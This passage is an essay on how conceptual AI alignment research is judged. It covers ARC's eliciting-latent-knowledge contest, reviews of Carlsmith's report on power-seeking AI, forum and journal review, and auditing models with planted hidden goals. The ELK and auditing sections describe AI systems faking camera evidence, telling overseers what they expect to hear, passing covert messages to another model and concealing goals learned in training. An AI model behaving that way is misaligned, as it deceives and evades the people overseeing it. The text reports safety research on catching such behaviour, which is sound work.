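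Hardt has also found that the rule works less well for language models, whose developers train them on different data. In 2024, he, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner showed that newer models beat older ones on popular benchmarks partly because their training had better prepared them for those kinds of questions. When the researchers gave every model the same preparation, much of the newer models' advantage disappeared.

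His defence applies to choosing between two methods tested on the same benchmark. The reliability of ImageNet's rankings doesn't help a reviewer choose between a benchmark paper and an essay on deceptive AI, because the two can't be put on one leaderboard.

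## Prizes, commissioned reviews and forum reviews for conceptual work

Essays on different problems are hard to compare, but a judge can make comparison easier by setting many people the same problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group founded by Paul Christiano, did this in early 2022. It offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice and Carol work on in Wentworth's essay. Others have commissioned reviews of one long report, written detailed reviews of forum posts, and asked a forum's users to reassess old posts.

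### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many locks, traps and other controls that people can't follow what the system does with them, but they can watch the room through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. It might choose a sequence that stops a thief, or one that lets the thief take the diamond while a picture of the diamond covers the lens, because the two forecasts look the same.

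To forecast the second video correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the picture over the lens, and in that sense it has the information that the diamond is gone. ARC wanted a way to train another component, the reporter, to answer questions about the room using that information. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would answer correctly in all of those cases. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal model of the room into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the camera is misleading people, which is when people most need accurate answers.

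### Breaking a proposal

Christiano and colleagues test ideas in a game between a builder and a breaker.

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which the training might fail, including how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder describes what a good reporter would do in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead.
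5. The builder can argue that the breaker's world is implausible, or that the training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another counterexample. Otherwise the builder has to find another proposal.

The builder might ask a person to operate the vault and try to fool other people who are watching. The operator knows what happened and can supply correct answers, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer will make mistakes in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator, but it will miss a trick that depends on physics no human understands.

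The builder might then give people AI assistants that do science for them and explain the results. But the breaker can imagine a world where the predictor learns such physics from data using far less computation than the assistants would need to explain it. ARC wanted a method that needs little more computation than training the predictor alone, so this proposal fails too.

ARC illustrated a winning contest entry by Sam Marks with a series of burglaries. In each one, the thief raises a screen showing a film of the diamond. This takes one second the first time, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. Almost nothing about the room changes between the ninth and tenth attempts, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers, but the human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is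 safe. A developer might therefore penalise any reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* answers this with the example of a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence hardly changes the predictor's state, but it may completely change the world the sentence describes. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply too.

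Rejecting this idea didn't require an experiment or proof that any real predictor stores sentences. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano explained that one plausible story of failure is enough for him to drop an algorithm, even if he doesn't know whether it would ever happen. Success is much harder to establish than failure, since a proposal may survive only because nobody has thought of the right counterexample yet.

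ARC avoided many disputes by counting only clear failures. The breaker has to argue that the AI system understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong, and that it knew better. Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of "knew" and accepted that human judgement would have to settle doubtful cases, but they thought every existing proposal failed too clearly for this to matter yet. One critic argued that a breaker can dismiss any solution if the builder may assume nothing about how the AI system works.

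### What the prize rewarded

According to *Prizes for ELK proposals* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an entry had to work in a world with nine unfavourable features that ARC had listed, or show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other. It didn't have to solve the whole problem. An entry that forced the breaker to assume something new about the world earned at least $5,000, and a promising idea that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000. ARC judged entries at its own discretion and offered to comment on rough outlines beforehand.

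ARC received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

Small differences between entries could decide who got a prize. Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter whose answers varied more, since the human simulator gives the same answer for a genuine video and a faked one. But a bad reporter could vary its answers by picking at random among the worlds that fit the video. ARC had already listed that counterexample, so the best of these entries received only an honourable mention.

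Others suggested rewarding answers that helped a second AI system with some task. A bad reporter could pass information to the second system through its choice of words, without telling people the truth. ARC thought this trick would almost always be available, so it again gave only honourable mentions to proposals that didn't block it. It gave prizes to entrants who did, for example by limiting the reporter to a few possible answers, because the breaker then needed a more specific kind of world as a counterexample.

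The size of an award therefore depended partly on how much the breaker had to assume, which no one can measure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also warned that failing to win did not consistently mean an idea was poor. So even with a shared problem and written rules, ARC could judge whether a proposal failed more reliably than it could judge how good a failed proposal was.

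The game also can't show whether the problem matters. ARC said the failures it described ["may or may not come up in practice"](#).

In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, urged people to enter the contest. He worried that alignment theorists get so little natural feedback that they can easily spend years on "fake progress". He liked ARC's method because it let researchers reject ideas every day, but he was unsure how relevant the problem would turn out to be.

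Christiano and colleagues defended working on the worst case by arguing that a method that works on human-level AI might break down soon afterwards, too late for anyone to develop another. The argument is reasonable, but a funder has to judge it like any other, because ARC could have judged all 197 entries correctly without learning whether any real system would ever become a human simulator.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found several ideas and counterexamples that were new to it, though most entrants had explored approaches it had already considered. In 2021 Christiano and his colleagues hoped to be well on the way, by the end of 2022, to a solution or a clear sense of why the problem was hard. ARC later published a paper on a different open problem, how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent, which it called central to its approach. Karnofsky wrote that the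 contest was mostly meant to find researchers for ARC to hire, so the lack of a solution doesn't mean the contest failed.

### Twelve reviews of one report

Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of a report that Joe Carlsmith drafted in April 2021, when he worked there. He estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He split the question into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5 per cent. He called this estimate "highly-unstable" in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

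The reviewers of Carlsmith's report included philosophers, alignment researchers and an academic computer scientist. Open Philanthropy asked them to read the report and answer a set of questions, listed in Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Short answers were fine, and Carlsmith would see them so that he could improve the next version. He eventually published 12 reviews, some with his replies, along with each reviewer's probabilities and main objections.

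Leopold Aschenbrenner's answers show how this format can locate a disagreement.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% | 25% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 65% |
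| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 20% |
| Losing power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All six | 5% | 0.5% |

The two men's totals differ by a factor of ten, yet they gave the same probability that alignment is hard. Aschenbrenner expected advanced AI to arrive later. He also thought people would usually manage to correct misaligned systems, with help from other AI systems and from control over computing power, and that any systems they failed to correct would probably have only slightly wrong values. A funder who saw only the totals might have paid for research on the difficulty of alignment to settle the disagreement, even though the two men agreed on that point.

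Other reviewers were much further apart. The philosopher David Thorstad's overall estimate was 0.00002 per cent, which one reader of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* found laughable. Another reader replied that very low probabilities aren't wrong in principle. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report clear, extensive and well reasoned, but thought 5 per cent was much too low and put his own figure above 77 per cent.

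Combining the numbers doesn't help much when they differ by a factor of nearly four million. The ordinary average of 77 per cent and 0.00002 per cent is about 38 per cent, while their geometric mean, which treats a halving and a doubling as equal changes, is about 0.04 per cent. A funder's estimate would therefore differ about a thousandfold depending on which of these two standard averages they used.

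The format may also have influenced the answers. Soares objected to multiplying probabilities along a chain of premises, since people may be reluctant to give any one premise a very high probability, or may forget to assume that the earlier premises are true. If a reviewer believes each of the six premises is 90 per cent likely but writes down 80 per cent, the product falls from 53 per cent to 26 per cent. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, thought the report should have asked how humanity could reach a safe state, instead of treating safety as the default and listing the steps to a catastrophe. Both objections concern how Carlsmith posed the question, so extra reviewers answering the same questions could all make the same mistake.

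Open Philanthropy gave Good Judgment a $231,000 contract to recruit superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, as extra reviewers who would assess the report and answer further questions about AI. That is $11,000 for each of the 21 who took part, although some of the money presumably went on organising the work. They completed nearly the same survey as the first reviewers, with an added question about whether a chain of premises biases estimates downwards. Their record is useful evidence of good judgement, but superforecasters usually earn it on questions that resolve within a few years, and the report's question runs to 2070.

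More discussion might not have brought the reviewers together. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a later study of 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. The groups worked together to find the sources of their disagreement, but neither moved much towards the other.

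A year after the draft, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, though it isn't clear that the reviews influenced the change. The reviews were more useful as criticism than as a verdict on the probability. Ben Garfinkel, for example, wanted a clearer account of planning's role in the argument, which Carlsmith could act on whichever probability was right.

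### In-depth reviews on the Alignment Forum

Few conceptual researchers can expect a funder to commission a dozen reviews of their work. In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to offer something like peer review for posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. They asked readers to suggest posts, and planned to write detailed reviews and ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful. They hoped to learn what a good review looked like and eventually write guidelines for an official process, so they started without fixed criteria.

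They reviewed a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what people could build with a trillion times more computing power, and a research agenda by Abram Demski on how AI systems might learn human norms. Three people worked on each review while also doing other work.

They wanted to know, among other things, whether any alignment researcher could usefully review any other's work, given how little the field's groups agree on. A couple of reviews by the same three people couldn't settle that, and the project didn't lead to a lasting system of review. In late 2022, during LessWrong's review of the previous year's posts, several researchers were still saying that the field needed one.

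### LessWrong's annual review

Every winter, LessWrong holds a review of posts that are at least a year old. Users nominate posts, write reviews, and then vote on how valuable each post has turned out to be. They can vote for or against a post, and strong votes use up more of a limited budget. The wait gives readers time to see whether anyone has used an idea or whether it only seemed exciting when it was posted. Users choose their own criteria, which is one reason they could give opposite scores to Wentworth's essay.

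In the 2022 discussion, an experienced alignment researcher said they didn't expect much from such a process. They thought a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused or made claims without arguing for them, but they doubted that reviewers would reason better than the authors, which they would have to do to correct these problems. They predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing and say little about its details. In the researcher's view, forum commenters already engaged poorly with details, and most didn't know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

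A defender of the review replied that this attitude was self-defeating. The critics presumably thought they reasoned better than the authors who frustrated them, and they were free to write the kind of review they wanted. The defender also thought it would help to publish the most popular posts alongside short statements from researchers who considered them mistaken. The researcher answered that everyone already knew the field was divided, and said they had written several technical reviews as comments on recent posts.

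Somebody else pointed out that a reviewer only needs to make different mistakes from the author, not fewer. The researcher conceded this but still doubted that forum reviewers would catch much. The point about different mistakes is sound and suggests choosing reviewers from outside the author's circle. But outsiders may be the least able to follow the details, as in the discussion's example of an agent-foundations researcher reviewing an interpretability paper.

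Another participant suggested splitting each review into two parts, one on whether the work is important and one on whether its details are right. Academic reviewers focus mostly on the details, while forum users mostly argue about importance. The defender of the annual review thought the two parts might also need to happen at different times, with detailed criticism soon after a post appears and a judgement of its importance a year or two later. This seems right, since an author can still fix a flaw in the first month, when nobody can yet tell what the work will lead to.

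The researcher also described the extra work that every public review requires. They often commented privately on colleagues' papers, and estimated that publishing the same comments would take about ten times as much work, because they would have to explain everything to readers with very different backgrounds and would hold themselves to a higher standard. Some participants wanted to solve this with a journal that paid its reviewers.

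### Choosing between the methods

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) contest probably made the best use of reviewers' time. ARC grouped about 90 per cent of the entries into families and answered each family with its own counterexamples, so one argument could deal with many entries. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report and of forum posts had to start again with each new piece of work. But before ARC could run the contest, its staff had to turn a vague worry into a problem with clear rules, and much conceptual research consists of that step. Someone who formulated a new problem of equal importance could not have entered that work in the contest.

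People agreed most easily where ARC had narrowed the question most. A builder can usually see that a counterexample works, but Carlsmith's reviewers gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of a million on the question funders care about most. High agreement is therefore a poor reason to prefer a method, because an organiser can always increase it by asking a less important question.

The methods also differ in how well they protect unfashionable work. A counterexample works equally well against a famous entrant's idea and an unknown entrant's, but ARC's interests determined what everyone worked on, and $274,000 can make a problem fashionable. Open Philanthropy chose Carlsmith's first reviewers, and one reader was surprised that so few were mainstream machine-learning researchers. Adding superforecasters brought in people with less stake in the field's arguments. LessWrong's delay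 should filter out brief enthusiasms, but it can do little about beliefs the site's users have held for years.

A prize like ARC's is the most useful of these results to an employer. An unknown applicant who wins one has shown that they can understand a difficult conceptual argument and get past every known objection to it. The win partly replaces the trusted reference that newcomers to conceptual work often lack. People whose ideas take longer than a contest to develop gain the least.

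A funder making one large decision would probably learn more from commissioned reviews like Carlsmith's, if it read the objections and ignored the average. LessWrong's reviews usually come too late to inform grant or hiring decisions, since a researcher may need the next grant or job before a post is old enough to review.

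## The ILIAD proceedings and the Alignment Journal

In the 2022 LessWrong discussion, some participants wanted a journal that paid its reviewers. The organisers of ILIAD, the 2024 conference on alignment theory, worked towards one in stages, beginning with papers from their own conference.

### From a conference to a journal

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD. The organisers asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The first issue of the Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) contained nine workshop papers and appeared more than eight months after the conference. The organisers thought the papers were good, but they called the delay silly and found it hard to apply a consistent standard.

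The organisers carried on because they thought academic publishing had no good venue for conceptual, mathematical and long-term alignment research. They also hoped to bring academics and alignment researchers together. Some academics thought alignment researchers ignored earlier literature and reinvented known results, as one reviewer had said of MIRI's online-learning paper. Some alignment researchers thought academics were slow and avoided the hard problems. The organisers saw a good deal of truth in both complaints.

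For their second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the ILIAD organizers aimed to finish reviewing papers within two months. They offered to pay reviewers and asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a reviewer abstract, a short public assessment for people deciding whether to read the paper.

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal in early 2026 and now run it as managing editors. They wanted to publish work that deserves closer checking than a blog post gets but a machine-learning conference would probably reject, for example because it doesn't improve a score on a well-known benchmark. They described much of this work as hard to evaluate.

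The founders gave no count of good papers that conferences had turned away, so the size of this gap is hard to judge. ILIAD did receive enough submissions for its first issue, which had been the organisers' main worry. But the proceedings let authors publish the same work elsewhere, so authors gave up little by submitting. The new journal doesn't allow this, except for preprints and large expansions of earlier papers, so a steady supply of good submissions to the journal would be better evidence that authors lacked a suitable place to publish.

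### Finding suitable reviewers

*An Alignment Journal*, published by Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues in April 2026, sets out detailed plans for the journal's review process. Editors would look for reviewers who knew the subject and wanted to read the paper, rather than assigning papers at random. Authors could suggest reviewers, though an editor would usually invite no more than one of them. The journal would list papers under review on its website, where any researcher could volunteer. Its staff were also testing language models to find reviewers, partly to reach people in neighbouring fields with no connection to the authors.

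The earlier model of an unbiased judge shows how much the choice of reviewers could matter. With one noisy signal per project, the judge accepted about 1.3 per cent of conceptual projects at a bar of 1. If three reviewers made independent errors of the same size, the judge could average their opinions and accept about 6 per cent. But reviewers with the same background tend to make the same mistakes. If half the variance in their errors were shared, three reviewers would raise the share of projects accepted only to about 3 per cent, and even an unlimited number couldn't raise it much above 4 per cent.

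Three reviewers from different backgrounds could therefore help someone writing a conceptual paper more than any number of reviewers from the same circle, if the outsiders understood the paper well enough to judge it as accurately as insiders would.

Relying on volunteers may work against this. Someone who offers to review a paper on decision theory probably already thinks decision theory matters. The founders expect this bias to be no larger than it is among reviewers whom authors suggest, and probably much smaller. The bias should do little harm when a reviewer checks a proof, but enthusiasts are less useful for judging whether the subject is important.

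### What reviewers earn

ODYSSEY's organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and another $100 for writing the reviewer abstract. They put the total at about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus $100 for the abstract. The Alignment Journal's founders proposed higher rates as a starting point.

| | ODYSSEY | Proposed for the journal |
|---|---|---|
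| Standard review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Twice the standard rate |
| Bonus for speed | None | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |
| Average cost per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

A reviewer would earn $500 for a standard review of a 20-page paper ($100 plus $20 per page). Delivering it within three weeks, a week early, would add $100, for a total of $600. A reviewer who wrote an excellent review of the same paper within two weeks, and then wrote the abstract, would earn $1,500.

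The founders compared their $3,000 with the $50,000 to $200,000 they said a typical American research paper costs to produce. But Daniel Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, and a reviewer who spent that long for $600 would make $6 an hour. The pay scale can cover a careful reading of one paper, but not the time to learn an unfamiliar research agenda, which a reviewer of conceptual work may need to do first.

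A reviewer of a 20-page paper would gain $500 by writing an excellent review and lose only $200 of the speed bonus by taking four weeks instead of two, so the bonus need not discourage long thought about a hard argument. But the reviewer gets the $500 only if someone recognises that the review is excellent. An editor can easily see that a reviewer has found a gap in a proof, but it is harder to tell whether an objection to a philosophical argument is deep. Reviewers of mathematics might therefore collect the higher rate more often than reviewers of philosophy, even if their work were equally good.

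The founders worried that payment might weaken reviewers' goodwill, cause quarrels about quality, or tempt editors to favour people they knew. Some reviewers couldn't accept the money, including most of those who work for the UK AI Security Institute and foreign graduate students on education visas. The journal planned to let them direct it to a non-profit instead, which the founders considered a much weaker incentive.

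ODYSSEY was the only trial of these ideas, and it can't show whether they work. When the founders described it in April 2026, they hadn't yet paid the reviewers or asked for their opinions of the scheme. The first reports had arrived promptly, but the conference deadline could explain that. Reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference.

### Private discussion and public names

Under the proposed rules, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but its authors don't know who is reviewing it, and the discussion between them is private. The journal normally publishes the reviewers' names if it accepts the paper. Reviewers of a rejected paper stay anonymous, but its authors can publish the discussion if they consider it unfair.

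These rules protect a junior reviewer who criticises a famous author. The founders acknowledged that they also let a reviewer get a good paper rejected without ever being named. The founders saw no point in hiding authors' names when most papers are already online and a language model may be able to guess who wrote them. But a reviewer who can't check an argument has some reason to rely on the author's reputation, so showing names probably hurts an unknown author more if the paper is conceptual than if it contains a proof.

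Outsiders should be able to learn more about the journal's rejections than about the Alignment Project's. A paper that leaves the public list without appearing in the journal has either failed review or been withdrawn by its authors. But editors also reject some papers before review, and those never reach the list.

### The reviewer abstract of a decision-theory paper

Daniel Herrmann wrote the reviewer abstract for "Communication & Trust", Abram Demski's ODYSSEY paper. Demski studied when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would be content to keep following it rather than modify itself. Roughly, the theory tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation.

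Herrmann identified two contributions and thought the more significant was perhaps Demski's definition of a fair decision problem, one that can penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. Demski also proved that, in certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. A second theorem gave conditions under which that trust is justified.

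Herrmann then said that the notation is dense, the theorems depend on strong assumptions, and readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He said the paper's value is that it clarifies a concept. He also pointed out that Demski's framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals, which limits its use for choosing between the theories.

A funder could learn much more from this than from ODYSSEY's acceptance of the paper. Open Philanthropy's advisers had compared MIRI's papers with what a graduate student could produce, and Demski's theorems might have done badly by that measure. Herrmann assessed the difficulty of the proofs separately from the usefulness of the definition, so a reader can value the definition without being impressed by the proofs.

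But he didn't discuss whether the paper would help anyone make an AI system safe. ODYSSEY asked reviewers to describe strengths, weaknesses and implications in 150 to 500 words, and to avoid an overall verdict so that readers could make up their own minds. A reader who already cares about decision theory can do that, but a funder choosing between decision theory and another subject would still need advice from someone else.

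The process may also make reviewer abstracts gentler than the private reviews. Authors can ask for changes and withdraw the paper if they don't get them, and a reviewer who signs the abstract criticises a colleague under their own name. ODYSSEY's organisers expected conflict over the wording but saw very little, which could mean the reviewers were fair or just polite.

### What the journal accepts

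The Alignment Journal published its initial scope in September 2026. Under this scope, a paper's claim must remain significant when any particular model, dataset or benchmark is removed. The claim might be a theorem, an impossibility result, a formal framework, a procedure with an analysed guarantee, or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". Authors can include experiments that test or support the claim.

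Editors decline benchmark and dataset papers without review. They do the same with evaluations of AI models that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, and with position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

This isn't necessarily a bias against measurable work. A specialised journal can reasonably leave out papers that other venues already publish. NeurIPS, for example, has a track for evaluations and datasets.

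Reviewers judge the remaining papers on correctness, insight and value. To meet the standard for value, a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read at that moment. The journal doesn't require strict originality, and technical difficulty isn't one of its criteria, so a simple idea has a better chance there than Yudkowsky expected it to have with MIRI's reviewers. But papers that matter only to a small group of enthusiasts could also meet the standard for value.

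The journal also seeks more negative results, including counterexamples and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain the failure. Under these rules, Wentworth's Alice might have been able to publish what she learned about why her problem was hard.

Requiring a claim to outlast any particular model favours general claims, whether they come from experiments or mathematics. The experiment with insecure code might qualify if its result holds for many models and the authors can explain why. But a general claim can still be irrelevant, and may outlast particular models because it has little to do with any real one. Turner came to think his post on power-seeking was irrelevant.

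### Speculative philosophy and the fear of looking soft

When Riedel and MacKinlay announced the journal, a reader asked whether it would take very speculative philosophy, including work that wasn't yet clear even to its author. The reader thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical, but conceded that such papers would be especially hard for reviewers to judge.

The journal replied that it could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field. It also said that publishing in areas with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal, because even a slight appearance of softness could hurt it at the start. It acknowledged that importance is subjective in pure mathematics too, though people don't always see it that way. It added that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered, and asked for examples of philosophy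 worth including. The reader suggested Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, but admitted that some exploratory essays probably couldn't go in a journal.

The journal's editors feared that other academics would trust philosophy less than mathematics, and they were willing to narrow the journal's scope for that reason. Nobody at the journal claimed in this exchange that philosophy was worth less. Outsiders' evaluability bias can therefore influence editors who don't share it.

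By September the journal was welcoming work that connected alignment with moral philosophy, including metaethics, which asks what moral claims mean and whether any of them are true. The philosopher Seth Lazar had become one of its eight senior editors, which may explain the change, since the journal had said that its scope would depend on whom it could recruit. This made the journal more open to philosophy, but the reader had asked about work that isn't clear to its own author, which is unlikely to be precise enough to be wrong.

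Asking for precision is sensible because it gives reviewers a definite claim to attack, as the Alignment Research Center's contest did. However, a claim can be precise even if no one can check it. Carlsmith gave a precise estimate of the risk from AI, but his reviewers could not determine whether it was right. Metaethicists also state exact positions, and they have disagreed about them for generations.

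The journal's standard for correctness makes this harder. It requires proofs to be true and arguments to be sound, which in philosophy usually means that the logic is valid and the premises are true. Reviewers can often verify a proof, but if they applied the soundness requirement literally, they would have to reject most metaethics or settle questions that metaethicists can't. In practice they will probably accept arguments that are clear and address the known objections, much as reviewers on ICML's position-paper track do.

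### A possible bias towards mathematics

Four of the journal's five examples of an acceptable claim are mathematical or formal, and so are most of the ten topics it especially welcomes. Editors also decline interpretability papers that report what researchers found inside a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. These rules give authors a reason to add a theorem, even though they no longer need a benchmark score.

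Even an unbiased judge with a high bar would probably accept more mathematics than philosophy, so a largely mathematical journal would not prove bias. The journal's standard for value could keep a correct proof from making up for doubtful relevance, if reviewers apply it as strictly as they check the proofs.

Software may make mathematics even easier to judge. The staff are developing a tool to find mistakes that an editor can quickly verify before a paper goes to reviewers. In a survey of similar tools, the Alignment Journal team gave most weight to a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Its organisers provided an AI-written review for each of 22,977 papers, for less than $1 per paper. Respondents to a survey about the trial rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. Finding technical errors was among the AI reviews' greatest strengths, but they were weak at judging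 novelty and significance.

If AI reviewers have the same strengths at the journal, they will reduce the work of checking whether a proof is correct but do little to show whether the proof matters. Editors could spend the time they save on thinking about relevance, or they could process more papers with proofs.

The choice of editors may keep the journal from becoming as insular as Kosoy thought MIRI had been. Kosoy is a senior editor, alongside professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, and the board includes people who work on machine learning, neuroscience and pure mathematics. They are less likely to share one view of the hard problem than the separate community of physicists that Wentworth proposed. But most of them are used to judging mathematical or experimental work, which may affect how they treat an essay without mathematics or experiments.

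### Open submissions and the first papers

The journal started inviting selected authors in September and, as planned, opened submissions to everyone in October. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. That day, the journal's homepage listed no published papers and four under review, for which it had found three of the nine reviewers it wanted.

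Three of the four papers are mainly mathematical. One works out when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another system's actions even if the reviewers are misaligned. Another analyses when optimising an imperfect substitute for human values leads to catastrophe. A third extends a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. The fourth paper reviews the limitations of more than 20 proposed ways to control superintelligent AI.

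None of the four papers is about moral philosophy, but this is weak evidence of the editors' preferences unless we know what else authors submitted. The review of control methods suggests that a paper can pass the first screening without a theorem. It also had two of its three reviewers, more than any of the mathematical papers had, though the numbers are far too small to mean much.

Most of the journal's promised benefits remain untested. Nobody has shown that the higher payments produce better reviews, or that reviewer abstracts, which the journal now calls review summaries, help people choose what to read. It is also unclear whether funders and employers will use the summaries. The founders hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission, and the turnaround times for the first papers will show how far they are from that goal.

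The Alignment Journal has promised to track how long reviews take, the burden on reviewers and the satisfaction of authors. These are fairly easy to measure, but the journal could do well on all of them while its reviewers misjudged the conceptual papers. It would learn more by sending some papers to two separate panels, as NeurIPS did, and comparing how often the panels agreed on philosophy papers and on mathematics papers. At $3,000 a paper, a second review of 100 papers would cost about $300,000. The journal's main backer, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, has paid for its first year.

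## The case for measurable progress in alignment auditing and automated research

The Alignment Journal turns away benchmark papers because other venues publish them. Some researchers think alignment needs far more quantitative measures, since without them researchers can't easily tell whether the field is making progress. Their case is strongest for alignment auditing, in which a researcher searches an AI system for tendencies that its developers didn't intend and may not have noticed. The system might flatter its users, cheat on coding tasks, or have a goal from training that it doesn't reveal when asked.

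### A score for audits

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Marks compared alignment with other parts of machine learning. People who design model architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so they know what their goal is and whether they have made progress. Alignment researchers, when asked about their goal, tend to say that flattery and cheating are only test cases for a general solution, which nobody can yet specify.

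Marks thought this vagueness caused several problems. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and nobody can tell which research programmes deserve more money, so people argue about it. A few senior researchers end up steering the field, although they disagree with each other and have little time to advise anyone. Researchers also get little sense of whether a project is going well until the paper is out and colleagues react to it.

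He proposed that auditing researchers should build tools that help an AI agent find flaws in other models more often. The idea came from experiments that he and his colleagues had just described in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. The experiments used model organisms, which are models in which researchers have planted a flaw. One had learned to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would rate highly, and to keep quiet about it. An investigator agent identified this goal in 13 per cent of its attempts, or 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many attempts. The paper also describes an agent that wrote tests for behaviours the researchers specified, and one that found seven of ten planted quirks by exploring models through many varied conversations.

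Marks cared more about what changed these success rates than about the rates themselves. The team gave its agents different sets of tools and measured which tools helped most. He thought other methods should be tested the same way. For example, several groups have invented ways to compare a model with an earlier version of itself, and they usually check whether the results look right. Marks would give such a method to an auditing agent and see whether the agent more often discovers that a model trained on insecure code has become broadly misaligned.

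Using an AI agent as the auditor matters because a human team that has solved one of these puzzles can't attempt it again without already knowing the answer. If a tool raises the success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 200 attempts with the tool and 200 without it for that gap to be twice its standard error, which is only practical with agents.

Testing an auditing tool 400 times on one planted flaw shows precisely how well it finds that flaw, but not how well it finds others. Marks acknowledged that only one high-quality model organism existed for open-ended audits, and that his team had used it both to improve its agent and to test it. He estimated that building it had taken one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. A reader argued that these model organisms were the hard and valuable part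 of the project. The reader expected most auditing methods to succeed almost always or almost never on a given flaw, so a ten-point gain on one flaw would matter less than finding a flaw that every other method had missed. Marks agreed about the model organisms but took small gains more seriously.

Planting flaws in a model lets researchers count both the flaws an auditor misses and its false alarms. But Marks saw a huge risk that a field that tested its tools only on planted flaws would end up with tools that work on little else. He suggested also testing on commercial models whose flaws emerged after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered people. Those tests would still leave out the flaws nobody has noticed, which auditors most need to find.

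### Whether researchers should know what to work on

Richard Ngo, whose position paper ICML had rejected, replied that "numbers-go-up science" was a contradiction in terms. He argued that great advances introduce new concepts, which nobody can rank against old ones on a scale chosen beforehand. If physicists after Galileo had picked a number to improve, they would have missed most of the progress that followed, because they did not know which number mattered.

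He also thought that most of the problems on Marks's list were healthy. Alignment is confusing, so newcomers should be unsure what to work on, and people should disagree about which programmes are succeeding. He considered judging research a scientist's core skill, and thought good scientists get a lot of feedback from the world before any colleague reads their paper. He wanted junior researchers to follow their own bets and understand misalignment better than anyone else, and he thought a bad metric would be worse than none because it would misdirect them.

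Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but said he was defending one particular metric, which he had reached after long thought about auditing, and asked for arguments against it. He pointed out that the examples from physics count against any concrete problem set in advance, whether or not it has a score. He thought the best way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem that nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945.

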